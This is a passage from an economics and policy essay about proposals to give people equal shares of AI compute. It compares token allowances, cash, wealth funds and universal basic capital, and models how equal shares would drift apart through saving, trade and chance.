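Other advocates start from fairness between people who have AI and people who don't. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, warns that justice, opportunity and self-government in the United States could come to depend on the size of a person's AI budget. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, takes his best examples from the courts. Landlords tend to win against tenants because they hire lawyers and tenants don't. Immigrants facing deportation are 35 percentage points less likely to be removed if they have a lawyer. Big law firms are now building their own AI models, while people who represent themselves don't know whether they are allowed to use AI.

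AI could narrow this gap if the weaker side had it. Frazier cites the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, who had law professors compare AI's answers to complex legal questions with those of other professors. They preferred the AI's answers 75% of the time. But neither this result nor the deportation figure shows how often a tenant with a good model would beat a landlord with a lawyer and the same model. The professors judged answers rather than trials, and the deportation figure measures what human lawyers achieve.

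Frazier expects similar gaps in business, medicine and schools. Large companies get priority for extra tokens and pay millions for them, and Microsoft estimates that 80% of the Fortune 500 use AI agents. He predicts that test scores will jump for pupils whose schools have good AI tools and teachers who know how to use them. He is less specific about politics, saying mainly that access to tokens increasingly means access to knowledge and the ability to govern oneself.

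Frazier proposes a federal "token floor". Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified AI companies. Every American would get a monthly allocation to spend on any certified model. Frazier imagines Maria, a taqueria owner in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer used it to reject her claim, and a competitor used it to undercut her prices. Maria has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. With the token floor, she could get legal help from one model and business advice from another.

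This plan differs from Altman's by letting people choose their model freely. Frazier thinks universal basic compute deserves exploration, but he objects to a single private company controlling what everyone receives. If Maria can take her tokens elsewhere, a company that quietly gives her worse service will lose her as a customer.

Some of Maria's problems need little compute. If an agent took 200 steps on her eviction case, reading 25,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each step, it would cost about $48 with Fable 5.2 or $12 with Kimi. That is far less than a lawyer's fee but far more than her free chatbot allows. A modest compute floor would cover it, and ten times as many tokens might not help her much more, because an eviction case has an end. Her competitor's advantage is harder to remove, because the competitor can keep paying agents to look for savings every day of the year, and a floor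 doesn't limit how much compute it buys.

Frazier would pay for the floor with a charge on the revenue of large AI companies, or by redirecting money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and broadband access. The fund spends about $8 billion a year. Spending all of it on compute would buy each of 340 million Americans about three ordinary questions a day at Kimi's prices, but would leave nothing for the broadband Maria needs to reach the models. Giving every American a $20 monthly subscription would cost about $82 billion a year at the retail price, which the United States could afford. The same subscription for everyone on Earth would cost about $2 trillion a year, twice what companies now invest in AI chips and data centres.

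A $20 subscription may not be enough for long. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes using ChatGPT so heavily for his work as a writer that it regularly stops answering for hours or even days on his $20 plan. When his partner asked what he wanted for Christmas, he thought of tokens. The next plan offers five times as much usage for $100 a month, which he could afford only by giving up other things.

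O'Malley recognizes that this is a comfortable person's complaint, and uses it to ask what will happen to people with less money. Until recently, how much thinking a person could put into a problem depended mostly on their own brain. Increasingly, it also depends on the AI they can pay for, and people with more money can buy more of it, with no obvious limit. He expects agents to become as necessary as smartphones, managing people's money and negotiating with the government over their benefits. If the poor have to do without agents, they will fall further behind, and he suggests that the political left should take up the cause.

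His argument holds, as he says, only if AI is as useful as its most optimistic supporters think and compute stays scarce and expensive. The first condition looks increasingly likely. The second is less certain for chatbots than for agents, but he is mostly worried about agents. A fairly small guaranteed amount of compute would also do a lot of good in cases like a benefits claim, where the claimant needs a few competent letters rather than a thousand agents.

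### Free subscriptions

Governments and companies have already given large groups of people access to AI, though usually as a subscription to one company's chatbot. Estonia and OpenAI announced in February 2025 that they would provide ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, to pupils in the tenth and eleventh years of school. The programme planned to start with about 20,000 pupils, or 1.5% of the population. It covers almost everyone in those school years, but not the general public.

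OpenAI's offer in India reached far more people but promised them less. From November 2025, anyone in India who signed up during a promotional period got a free year of ChatGPT Go, which had higher limits than the free version and normally cost 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. OpenAI, not the Indian government, decided who qualified and for how long. When the year ended, users had to pay or go back to the free version.

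Neither scheme comes close to giving people an equal share of compute. The company can change the subscriptions' usage limits, and subscribers can't move their subscriptions to another provider or save or sell what they don't use. This makes a subscription more like a free library card than a share of compute. For people who mainly want answers to questions, a subscription may be good enough.

### People who can't use their share

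Most people would have trouble using up a billion tokens. Someone who spends an hour a day reading a chatbot's answers reads about 24 a day, which adds up to roughly 7 million tokens a year, less than 1% of the allowance. Agents could use the rest, but many people don't have enough work to keep an agent running constantly, and billions have no reliable internet connection.

Altman answers that people could give away, pool or sell their tokens. Each option depends on someone else having a good use for them.

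Donating tokens would work well on a moderate scale. If a million people each gave a billion tokens to a cancer institute, it could run 144,000 B300s for a year, which is a very large amount for one institute. But cancer research is limited by laboratory work as well as by thinking, so after a while more tokens would mostly produce hypotheses that nobody had time to test. Donors would also need some way to tell which institutes deserved their tokens.

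Pooling has a stronger case, and *Three Observations* contains an argument for it that Altman doesn't draw out. Altman writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He also writes that the economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If value grew exponentially with intelligence, it would grow as a power of resources. Since it grows faster than any exponential, it would eventually outgrow every power of resources. So beyond some point, doubling the compute would more than double the value, and a thousand people would get more out of one joint project than out of a thousand separate ones.

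This is also a reason not to split the compute in the first place. If large amounts are worth disproportionately more, a few enormous projects produce more than eight billion small ones. But the premises are about building and running ever better models, and everyday requests probably don't follow the same rule. For example, Maria's first hour of legal advice is worth far more to her than her hundredth.

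Resale is the most general answer, because people can sell their share without having a project to use it on or a charity to give it to. Their earnings would depend on what buyers would pay. At Kimi's current price, everyone's billion tokens together would cost $80 trillion a year, about two thirds of world output, so the price would have to be far lower. If people and companies were willing to spend 5% of world output, about $6 trillion, on all 20 quintillion tokens, each million tokens would sell for 30 cents, and a person's whole share would bring in $300 a year.

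The price of a share depends on how much money the world spends on AI and what fraction of the capacity goes into equal shares, not on the number of tokens. If the world produced a thousand times as many tokens and buyers still spent $6 trillion, each token would be worth a thousandth as much, and a share would still sell for $300. An extra $300 a year would be a real help to the poorest people, but Lucía would barely notice it.

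Resale also makes cheating profitable. Someone with a thousand false identities could collect a thousand shares and sell them, so the issuer would have to verify that each recipient is a real person who hasn't already signed up. Altman has backed one solution, the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, which identifies people by scanning their irises. TechSpot noted that several countries had temporarily banned Worldcoin or told it to stop over privacy concerns. A compute scheme under OpenAI's control would probably attract the same suspicion.

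Altman's enthusiasm for the idea drew suspicion from the start. One reader commenting on Slashdot's report compared it to the farm lobby's support for welfare programmes that spend money on farm products. A seller of AI naturally likes the idea of a guaranteed market for it. Weeks adds that nobody can pay rent with compute, and that people who depend on a company for their share are its customers rather than citizens with a vote on how the scheme works. Allowing people to resell their share would at least partly answer the objection about rent. But people who sell their whole share every year are in effect receiving a small universal basic income, paid through a token market at a price that nobody can guarantee.

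## The view that people should receive money or capital instead

If many people would sell their compute, a government could give them cash directly. Lucía could spend hers on tokens, and someone with no use for AI could spend theirs on rent. Economists usually raise this objection when a government wants to hand out a particular good. A compute grant is a transfer in kind, like food stamps, and people who would rather have something else benefit less from it than from a cash payment that costs the government the same amount.

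### Lucía and Ernesto

Suppose tokens cost 30 cents per million, so a yearly share of a billion tokens sells for $300. Lucía has plenty of work for agents and would get $600 worth of benefit from a billion tokens. Her neighbour Ernesto, a retired bus driver, mostly asks a chatbot about football and his prescriptions, so a billion tokens are worth only $60 to him. The table shows how much each of them benefits if the government gives them $300 each, or a billion tokens each.

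| | Lucía | Ernesto |
|---|---|---|
| $300 in cash | $600 | $300 |
| A billion tokens, resale allowed | $600 | $300 |
| A billion tokens, resale barred | $600 | $60 |

If Lucía and Ernesto each receive $300 in cash, Lucía buys a billion tokens and Ernesto puts his money towards a hearing aid. If they receive tokens they can sell instead, Lucía keeps hers and Ernesto sells his, so the result is the same except for the cost of selling. If a broker takes 10%, Ernesto ends up with $270.

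If the government bars resale, Ernesto loses $240 and Lucía gains nothing, though she can still buy extra tokens from AI companies. But if the government divided all the world's compute into shares that nobody could sell, she couldn't buy more at any price. Ernesto's spare tokens would go to waste, although she could have done hundreds of dollars' worth of work with them.

A grant of compute that people can't sell is as good as cash for anyone who would have bought at least that much anyway, so the size of the grant matters a lot. A grant of 7 million tokens a year, enough for an hour of chatbot answers a day, would waste little on regular users, but Altman's billion tokens would waste a great deal unless people could sell them.

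The example also assumes that the price stays at 30 cents per million tokens. If it doubled, $300 would buy half a billion tokens, while the grant would still provide a billion. If it fell to 3 cents, $300 would buy ten billion tokens, and Ernesto could sell his billion for $30. People are therefore better off with the compute grant if the price rises and with cash if it falls. A government could give them some of both benefits by paying cash and raising the payment whenever tokens became more expensive.

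### How much control people get

One weakness of cash is that people who live on government payments depend on the government to keep paying. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI consider a future in which AI and robots could do most human jobs. They sort the main proposals by how much control each gives people over capital, meaning the companies, machines and buildings that produce income. They leave aside how the government raises the money and how much it raises.

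| Proposal | What people receive | How they control the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of capital | They don't |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | They elect politicians, who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from assets the government owns | The government they elect also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own income-earning assets, such as shares | They vote as shareholders themselves |

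Machines that each owner could switch off would go one step further. Trammell and Ho point out that control has more than one dimension, so the order is only rough. A democratic government that used its fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of small shareholders would have, and shares can also come without votes.

Another advantage of wealth funds and personal shares over taxes is that shareholders receive dividends wherever the company operates. Uruguay's government, for example, has little power to tax American AI companies, but a Uruguayan wealth fund could own shares in them.

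The usual argument for more control is that a universal basic income could disappear once the government and the rich no longer need anyone's work, because people living on a payment couldn't strike to defend it. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since nearly every rich country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose work it doesn't need. But they see why people might want a stronger guarantee.

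They don't say where universal basic compute would go on their scale, and where it belongs depends on its form. A monthly token allowance belongs near universal basic income, because a company owns the chips and a government can cancel the programme. Legal ownership of a chip in someone else's data centre is closer to universal basic capital. A chip at home gives its owner more control than a share certificate, since the owner decides what it does. However, it gives no control over AI companies. Lucía could own a B300 and still have no say in what Anthropic trains or who may use Mythos, while a large group of shareholders might have one.

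### Reasons to give something other than cash

People who receive cash could buy shares or compute with it, so a government needs a reason to choose for them. Trammell and Ho give three: people may make poor choices, one person's choice may affect others, and the government may be able to provide something more cheaply than individuals can buy it.

They worry that people used to living on wages may make poor choices, saving too little of their basic income or investing it badly. Compute would do little to solve this, because tokens are meant to be spent and chips are a bad way to save. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, new hardware that matches a $43,000 B300 will cost about $11,600 five years later, so the B300 will be worth no more than about that, even if it still runs perfectly. Its owner could rent it out in the meantime, but would have to put much of the rent aside to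 replace it. Shares that people can't sell would be a better way to make them save.

People might also spend too little on AI because they have never used a good agent and don't know what it could do for them. This is probably true of many people today, but a free trial would fix it for much less money than a permanent grant.

Cloud companies already run large data centres, which provide compute more cheaply than individuals could, and sell that compute to anyone with money, so Lucía doesn't need a government grant to benefit. A government might get a discount by buying tokens in bulk, as Frazier proposes, though probably not while chips are scarce. Scale is a better argument for wealth funds than for compute grants, because small investors often can't buy shares in private companies. OpenAI was still private in July 2026, so Ernesto couldn't simply have spent his $300 on its shares.

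The best case for giving people compute rather than money is its effect on others. Trammell and Ho worry that in a world of self-replicating drones, the richest people could turn their capital into political power. They compare wide ownership of capital to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects even the neighbours of gun owners from an oppressive state. Legal AI could work in a similar way. If most tenants in a building can contest an unlawful eviction, the landlord may stop attempting them, which also protects tenants who never use AI. Ernesto would not consider this benefit when deciding whether to sell his tokens.

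For that reason, the argument supports a grant that people can't sell, but Ernesto's tokens go to waste under such a grant. The argument also has to account for harm, because a fraudster's use of tokens affects other people. A grant also does little to stop anyone from becoming too powerful. In Altman's version, 12 quintillion of the world's 20 quintillion tokens stay on the open market, and a company that bought them all would have 12 billion times as many as one person's share. Preventing that would require a limit on the largest holders, whether or not everyone else received a share.

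### The economics of owning capital

If AI takes over most work, governments that want to pay people a basic income will need a new source of money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a government can raise by taxing wages. In their model, as a share of everything the economy produces, the maximum is

(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a)),

where a is the share of income that goes to capital and e measures how strongly people cut their working hours when tax reduces their pay. Capital's share is now about a third. If e is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output. If capital's share rises to 90%, the maximum falls to under 10%, well below the 25% or so that the United States now collects from all taxes together.

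They expect a tax on consumption to replace taxes on wages at first. People who live off their wealth would pay it as well as workers, and it doesn't discourage saving if the rate stays constant. Later, AI systems might own most capital and reinvest what they earn, so little of that income would fund human consumption. The government would then have to tax their capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year.

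The model makes strong assumptions. People differ only in how productive they are and how much wealth they start with. Tax rates are flat and never change, and the government pays everyone the same amount. In the main version, capital earns a normal competitive return. An extension adds income from assets in fixed supply, such as land.

Korinek and Lockwood also recommend giving people a stake in AI companies early, through wealth funds or universal basic capital. This advice comes from their policy discussion, not from a formal result. They see it as insurance against uncertainty about AI. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should earn a lot just as wages and income tax disappear. A fixed token allowance would be much worse insurance, because cheap AI would lower its resale value just when people needed to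 replace lost wages.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* is even more favourable to universal basic capital. Its argument starts from the fact that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit. In the United States, the Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one person has everything) is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A shift of income from work, which is distributed fairly equally, to capital would therefore make incomes more unequal.

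In the paper's model, producing anything requires both physical capital and thinking, and either humans or AI can do the thinking. If AI can do all of it, thinking becomes abundant and physical capital becomes the bottleneck. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of chips, robots and other machines, while the shares going to AI software and human workers eventually shrink towards zero. If some essential tasks still need people, human workers keep a substantial share. The model assumes that humans remain in control of AI, and it predicts the direction of these changes but not their size.

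GPU World is probably closer to the case where people remain necessary, because its AI never becomes superhuman. Wages would remain an important source of income, and people would have less need for another. But if AI becomes able to do everything, the model gives a reason to prefer compute to shares in AI developers. A developer that sells access to its AI may earn little once competitors offer something similar, while data centre owners could earn a great deal.

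This helps only people who own compute that stays up to date, and neither a token allowance nor a single chip would give them that. A fund that owned data centres, kept replacing their chips and paid everyone an equal dividend would work much better. It would be a form of universal basic capital invested in compute.

*Redistributive Policies* argues that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their capital, because otherwise the reduction in inequality "would collapse". This restriction is similar to the resale ban that hurt Ernesto, but it would hurt him much less, because he would still get the dividend in cash and could spend it on whatever he likes, even though he couldn't sell his part of the fund.

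In principle, a government could give people the same income by taxing capital and paying a universal basic income. The paper suggests this would be less durable, because the owners would still have the capital. They could hide it, move it abroad, or lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits.

The paper also discusses a plan that would share the value of compute without giving anyone compute or capital. Governments would cap the total production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay before they built anything, which makes the charge harder to evade than a tax. The companies would still own all the machines and decide how to use them.

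### Offers of equity in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to offer the public some of their equity. OpenAI's April policy paper proposed a public wealth fund that would invest across the AI economy. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the returns would go directly to American citizens, according to *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On the web page that presents the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

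The idea became more concrete in the summer, when OpenAI proposed donating 5% of its shares to such a fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same percentage, with Alaska's oil fund as the model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

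Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take a far larger stake, half the stock of large AI companies, through a one-time tax. His office projects that the fund could reach $7 trillion. The table divides both stakes among 340 million Americans and shows how many ordinary questions to Kimi K3.1 Pro each person's dividend would buy if the fund paid out 4% of its value a year.

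| | Total value | Per American | Yearly dividend | Questions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported 5% | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 | 0.7 |
| Sanders's fund, as projected | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 | 113 |

OpenAI's offer is so small that each American would get $50 a year even if the company became ten times as valuable. Similar donations from Google, Meta and Anthropic would help, but none had commented publicly on the idea when the report appeared.

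Sanders's plan would pay Americans more than twice the $300 a year that Altman's billion tokens might sell for. It resembles the one-time tax on existing wealth that Korinek and Lockwood analyse. In theory, such a tax does no damage if nobody expects it, because investors can't undo investments they have already made. But Korinek and Lockwood consider it unworkable in practice, because investors would see it as expropriation and could never be sure that the government wouldn't repeat it. People might then invest less in AI, which could lower the fund's projected value.

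Neither plan would give Lucía or Ernesto anything, because they live in Uruguay. If Sanders's fund belonged to everyone on Earth, each person would own about $850 of it and receive $34 a year.

Anthropic announced its own fund in October. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If each increase builds on the last, a tenfold rise in value would allow five additions and bring the stake to 15%. This is philanthropy on Trammell and Ho's scale, because Anthropic will own the fund outright and nobody will have a right to a share. The company may give the money to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations". Axios reports that Anthropic has also backed capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people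 whose jobs AI threatens.

Critics doubt the companies' motives. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt. Lichtenberg quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the April paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* reports that OpenAI lobbied California's governor to veto a safety bill that included a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. OpenAI may have objected to state regulation rather than to the cluster, but its support for public access to AI has been selective.

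A government stake also creates a conflict of interest. In July the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. If the government owned part of OpenAI, delaying a dangerous model would cost the public fund money. With a 5% stake, the temptation to allow the release might be small, but under Sanders's plan the government would own half of every large AI company it regulates. Taxing the companies and giving people cash would reduce this problem, though a government that relied on AI for revenue would still have some reason to regulate it leniently.

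### When money can't buy AI

Supporters of universal basic compute have a good reply to all of this. Money is useful only if somebody is willing to sell.

If AI companies found they could earn $2 per million tokens by running their own agents, for instance to design products or trade shares, they would no longer sell tokens for 30 cents per million. At $2, Lucía's $300 would buy 150 million tokens instead of a billion. If a company thought its best model gave it a decisive advantage over competitors, it might refuse to sell access at any price, as Zuckerberg fears.

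In 2026, money alone was already not enough to get some AI, including Mythos, which required authorisation. Axios quotes David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, who says "skyrocketing token prices and endless GPU queues" have locked out millions of developers, researchers and businesses. Sherman has an interest in saying this because his company offers an alternative to the big clouds, but chips were in short supply.

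A reserved share of compute would protect Lucía from the higher price, but not necessarily from a refusal to sell. If her tokens work only on the models a company chooses to offer, the company can keep its best model out of the scheme, and any government delay to a model's release would affect token holders too. A B300 at home would keep working whatever the companies did, but it could run only smaller open models.

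Shares offer partial protection. If AI companies keep their best models to themselves and make enormous profits with them, their shareholders get richer, and under universal basic capital everyone would be a shareholder. But Lucía could receive a generous dividend and still lose all her clients to a company whose AI she isn't allowed to use. The dividend would be enough for Ernesto, who mainly needs income.

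A cheaper solution might be to give people cash and require AI companies to serve every customer on the same terms, as Goodman suggests. Lucía could then buy the best model and Ernesto could buy his hearing aid. This would stop companies from refusing particular customers, but it wouldn't help if a company sold to nobody or could outbid everyone for chips. In those cases, only a reserved share would guarantee people any compute.

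In GPU World, such cases would be rare, because no company can pull ahead with a better model and plenty of compute should be for sale. Cash would do nearly everything a compute grant could, with less waste. A grant would be much more valuable if AI kept improving and a few companies were racing to build the best model. But those companies would then gain the most from using the reserved chips themselves, and would have the most reason to fight the scheme.

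## Whether equal shares would stay equal once people save and trade

Suppose a scheme gave everyone on Earth the same amount of compute on 1 January 2040. By that evening, some people would have more than others. How unequal their shares became after that would depend on how much people saved, how lucky they were, and whether they held a chip or a yearly allowance.

### A million small payments

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the best-known argument that free people will upset any fixed distribution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* recounts, he asks readers to imagine that society has just distributed income in whatever way they think fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain play. They are all happy with the deal, but Chamberlain is now $250,000 richer and income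 is no longer distributed in the way readers thought fair.

Equal shares of tokens would also become unequal through trade. Suppose everyone gets Altman's billion tokens a year, and a million people each give Lucía 1,000 tokens for a security checker she wrote. Each of them gives up a millionth of a year's allowance, and Lucía then has twice the standard share. With a hundred million customers, she would have 101 shares.

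Nozick thinks it would be wrong to undo this. If the starting shares were just and every payment was voluntary, he can't see how the result could be unjust. People who bought nothing from Lucía still have their full billion. He also thinks people never really owned their shares if they weren't free to dispose of them. The philosopher Hillel Steiner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, joked that theories of fair patterns "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

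John Rawls, whose theory of justice was one of Nozick's main targets, replied that a fair society would announce its taxes in advance, so people would earn their money knowing that some of it would go to others. On this view, Chamberlain was entitled only to the part of the $250,000 that the published rules left him. The encyclopedia suggests Nozick could answer that people's tastes and opportunities change unpredictably, so a government that wants to maintain its pattern will have to keep changing the rules, and some of the changes will take away things it had promised people they could keep.

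That answer works against a government that tries to keep holdings equal, but it is much weaker against a yearly allowance. A rule that gives everyone an equal part of 40% of the world's compute every January can stay the same for a century, whatever people do with their tokens during the year. Lucía keeps her 101 shares' worth and gets the same new allowance as her customers.

Cohen (1995), in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, subtitled "how patterns preserve liberty", set out to defend socialism against Nozick's argument. Patterns might preserve liberty partly because people who bought nothing can still be affected when someone else gets rich. If Lucía uses her extra tokens to outbid Ernesto for something scarce, he is worse off, although nobody took any of his share. Even her customers might each prefer a world of equals and still buy the checker, because one person's boycott changes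 nothing. A tax that everyone agreed to beforehand would let them buy the checker and stay equal.

The moral dispute is still open, but it is hard to deny Nozick's factual claim that shares people can trade won't stay equal unless some rule keeps resetting them.

### Savers and spenders

Ordinary differences in thrift are enough to make holdings very unequal, even without anyone like Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose everyone starts with one B300, and renting it out earns 20% of its value each year, after repairs and replacement. A tenth of people use half of this income to buy more compute, so their holdings grow by 10% a year. Everyone else spends all of it.

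| Years | One saver's holding, in B300s | Savers' share of all compute | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 22% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 43% | 0.33 |
| 30 | 17.4 | 66% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 117 | 93% | 0.83 |

After thirty years, a tenth of the population owns about two thirds of the compute, though nobody has cheated or been unusually clever. The spenders are no poorer than when they started, since each still owns a whole B300 and has received its income every year. But when they bid for anything scarce, they now compete with people who each own 17 times as much compute.

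The result depends heavily on the 20% annual return. If compute earned only 5% a year, the savers would have 19% of all compute after thirty years, which few people would find alarming. Returns usually fall as capital piles up, so much depends on whether returns on compute would fall too.

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that with advanced enough AI, returns on capital would stop falling as capital accumulates. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and workers' wages rose. Saving by the rich therefore raised inequality less than it otherwise would have.

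If robots can do the work, this correction disappears, because a shortage of workers no longer makes each added machine less useful than the last. Capital owners' share of income rises towards 100%, and people who save a larger part of their income pull ahead indefinitely. On this view, wealth would end up with those who start richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and bind their heirs to do the same.

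The right amount of risk here means something like the amount given by the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. If everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, the people who invest roughly by this rule eventually own nearly everything, because the wealth of cautious investors grows too slowly to keep up and reckless investors lose everything.

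Trammell and Patel estimate that incomes would settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 even if everyone saved alike, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Their estimate is so high because people own such unequal amounts of capital today. If everyone started with the same amount and then behaved identically, the Gini coefficient would stay at zero. An equal division of compute would therefore remove one of their two causes of inequality, unequal starting ownership, but not the other, differences in behaviour.

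Large holders would also start to earn higher returns than small ones. The fastest-growing companies are often private and closed to small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Large holders of compute may also get more out of each chip.

### Doubts about the premises

The conclusion follows almost automatically from the premises, but the premises are much easier to doubt. AIs would have to be better than people at all work, including investing, while people still owned them and made the important decisions. Courts would have to protect fortunes of any size. Governments would have to redistribute very little, even though voters would be living in the most unequal society in history. Voters would probably tax the rich heavily if democracy survived. If it didn't, whoever had seized power would decide who owned what, and might not let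 people keep what they had saved.

A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects AIs to end up with the capital because they will understand new kinds of assets sooner than people do. In that case, differences between thrifty and careless humans would matter little. Someone could also accept the whole forecast and not mind it. If the poorest person can live splendidly, someone else's larger fortune isn't obviously a problem unless it buys power over that person, which a fortune in compute might well do.

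Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy than many who accept their economic analysis. They argue that redistribution should get easier once a society no longer depends on hard work, because it won't need to let people keep most of their earnings as an incentive. The obstacle they worry about most is that capital can move abroad. Investors who dislike one country's tax can put their next machines in another, and most of the stock will move sooner if it consists of chips, which wear out much faster than factories.

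In GPU World, where people remain necessary, the old correction would still partly work. As chips became plentiful, each would earn less, and the people who can use them well would earn more. Savers would still pull ahead, but 20% a year for thirty years would be unlikely.

### Whether inequality would freeze instead

An essay on the blog No Set Gauge, published before Trammell and Patel wrote, differed from them in predicting that whoever was rich at the start would keep the same relative lead forever. Once AI did all the work, including starting companies, nobody could rise by talent or effort. Everyone would also get equally good investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate.

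If everyone's holdings grow at the same rate, their relative shares never change, whether they start out equal or unequal. The author finds this horrifying, but it would be excellent news for someone who wants equal shares.

Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, gives several reasons to doubt that people's relative wealth would become fixed. One is that some people save more than others, as in the savers' model, but here the gap grows much faster. Suppose investments multiply a thousandfold in a year and everyone gets a basic income of $50,000. A year later, a person who invested half of it has $25 million, while a neighbour who had the same income and investment opportunities but spent everything has no savings.

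Alexander suspects that the largest gap might eventually be between generations. People alive at the beginning would have had a thousand years to collect and invest their payments by the time someone born later started. The savers' model has a smaller version of this gap. A child who gets one B300 in the thirtieth year gets the same share everyone's parents got, but competes with people who own 17.

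He also thinks governments would quite likely tax wealth enough to reverse all this. Large families might help too, since a fortune split among four children in each generation soon becomes ordinary. But he doubts this would solve the problem, because some rich people would have few children.

### Luck

Shares would become unequal even if everyone were equally thrifty and skilled. Physicists and mathematicians study this with the yard-sale model, in which people meet in random pairs to trade. Somebody always pays slightly too much or too little, so each trade moves a little wealth from one person to the other. A fair coin flip determines who gains. The amount at stake is a fraction of the poorer person's wealth, since few people risk more than they own.

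Suppose Lucía and Ernesto have 100 hours of compute each and repeatedly bet 20% of the poorer one's holding on a fair coin flip. Lucía loses the first flip, leaving her with 80 hours and him with 120. The next stake is 16 hours, 20% of her 80, so she will end up with either 96 or 64. The flip is fair because her expected holding is still 80, but even a win doesn't bring her back to 100. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which stakes shrink as someone gets poorer and recovering takes a longer run of wins.

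If they carry on forever, one of them ends up with everything. Börgers and Greengard (2023) give a short proof for any number of traders in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*. They measure concentration by adding up the squares of everyone's holdings. In the example, this sum is 20,000 when both have 100 hours and 20,800 when one has 120 and the other 80. A fair trade raises it on average by twice the square of the stake, here 2 × 20² = 800. The sum can't exceed its value when one person owns everything, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. Since each stake is a fraction of the poorer trader's holding, that happens only when all but one have practically nothing left.

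A trader's chance of ending up as the sole owner equals their starting share. If eight billion people started with equal shares, each would have the same chance, and all but one would lose their share. The proof also covers coin tosses that favour the richer trader.

Börgers and Greengard call the model a caricature. Nobody in it earns wages or produces anything, and in every trade one side gains only what the other loses. When Lucía buys an hour of compute at a posted price, she and the seller are usually both better off, and the pricing error is tiny. Tiny errors also take a long time to matter. With stakes of 1%, luck typically takes roughly 5,000 trades to double or halve a poorer trader's holding.

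In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, Tufts mathematician Bruce Boghosian describes a more elaborate version, in which his group added redistribution, an advantage for the rich, and debt. With three adjustable numbers, the model reproduces the distribution of Americans' wealth over three decades to within a sixth of a percent. If the advantage of the rich is stronger than redistribution, a vanishingly small group holds a fixed share of all wealth, equal to one minus the ratio of redistribution to advantage. For the United States in 2016, redistribution was estimated at 0.036 and the advantage at 0.050, so that share was 28%.

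The close fit is some evidence that chance matters more than people like to think, but differences in saving or talent could produce a similar curve.

The outcome also depends on who trades with whom. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a result for people who trade only with certain neighbours. In many such networks, nobody ends up with everything. Some traders become rich, but none of them has a rich neighbour. Compute offers little of this protection, because an hour on a chip in Texas is as useful to a buyer in Montevideo as an hour on one next door.

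Redistribution protects people better. If a levy takes even a small fraction of everyone's holding after each round and shares it equally, nobody can end up with everything, because each person always has at least that fraction of the average. But a 1% levy guarantees only 1% of the average, and supporters of equal compute don't want a rule that could leave most people with a hundredth of an equal share.

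### Chips that lose their value

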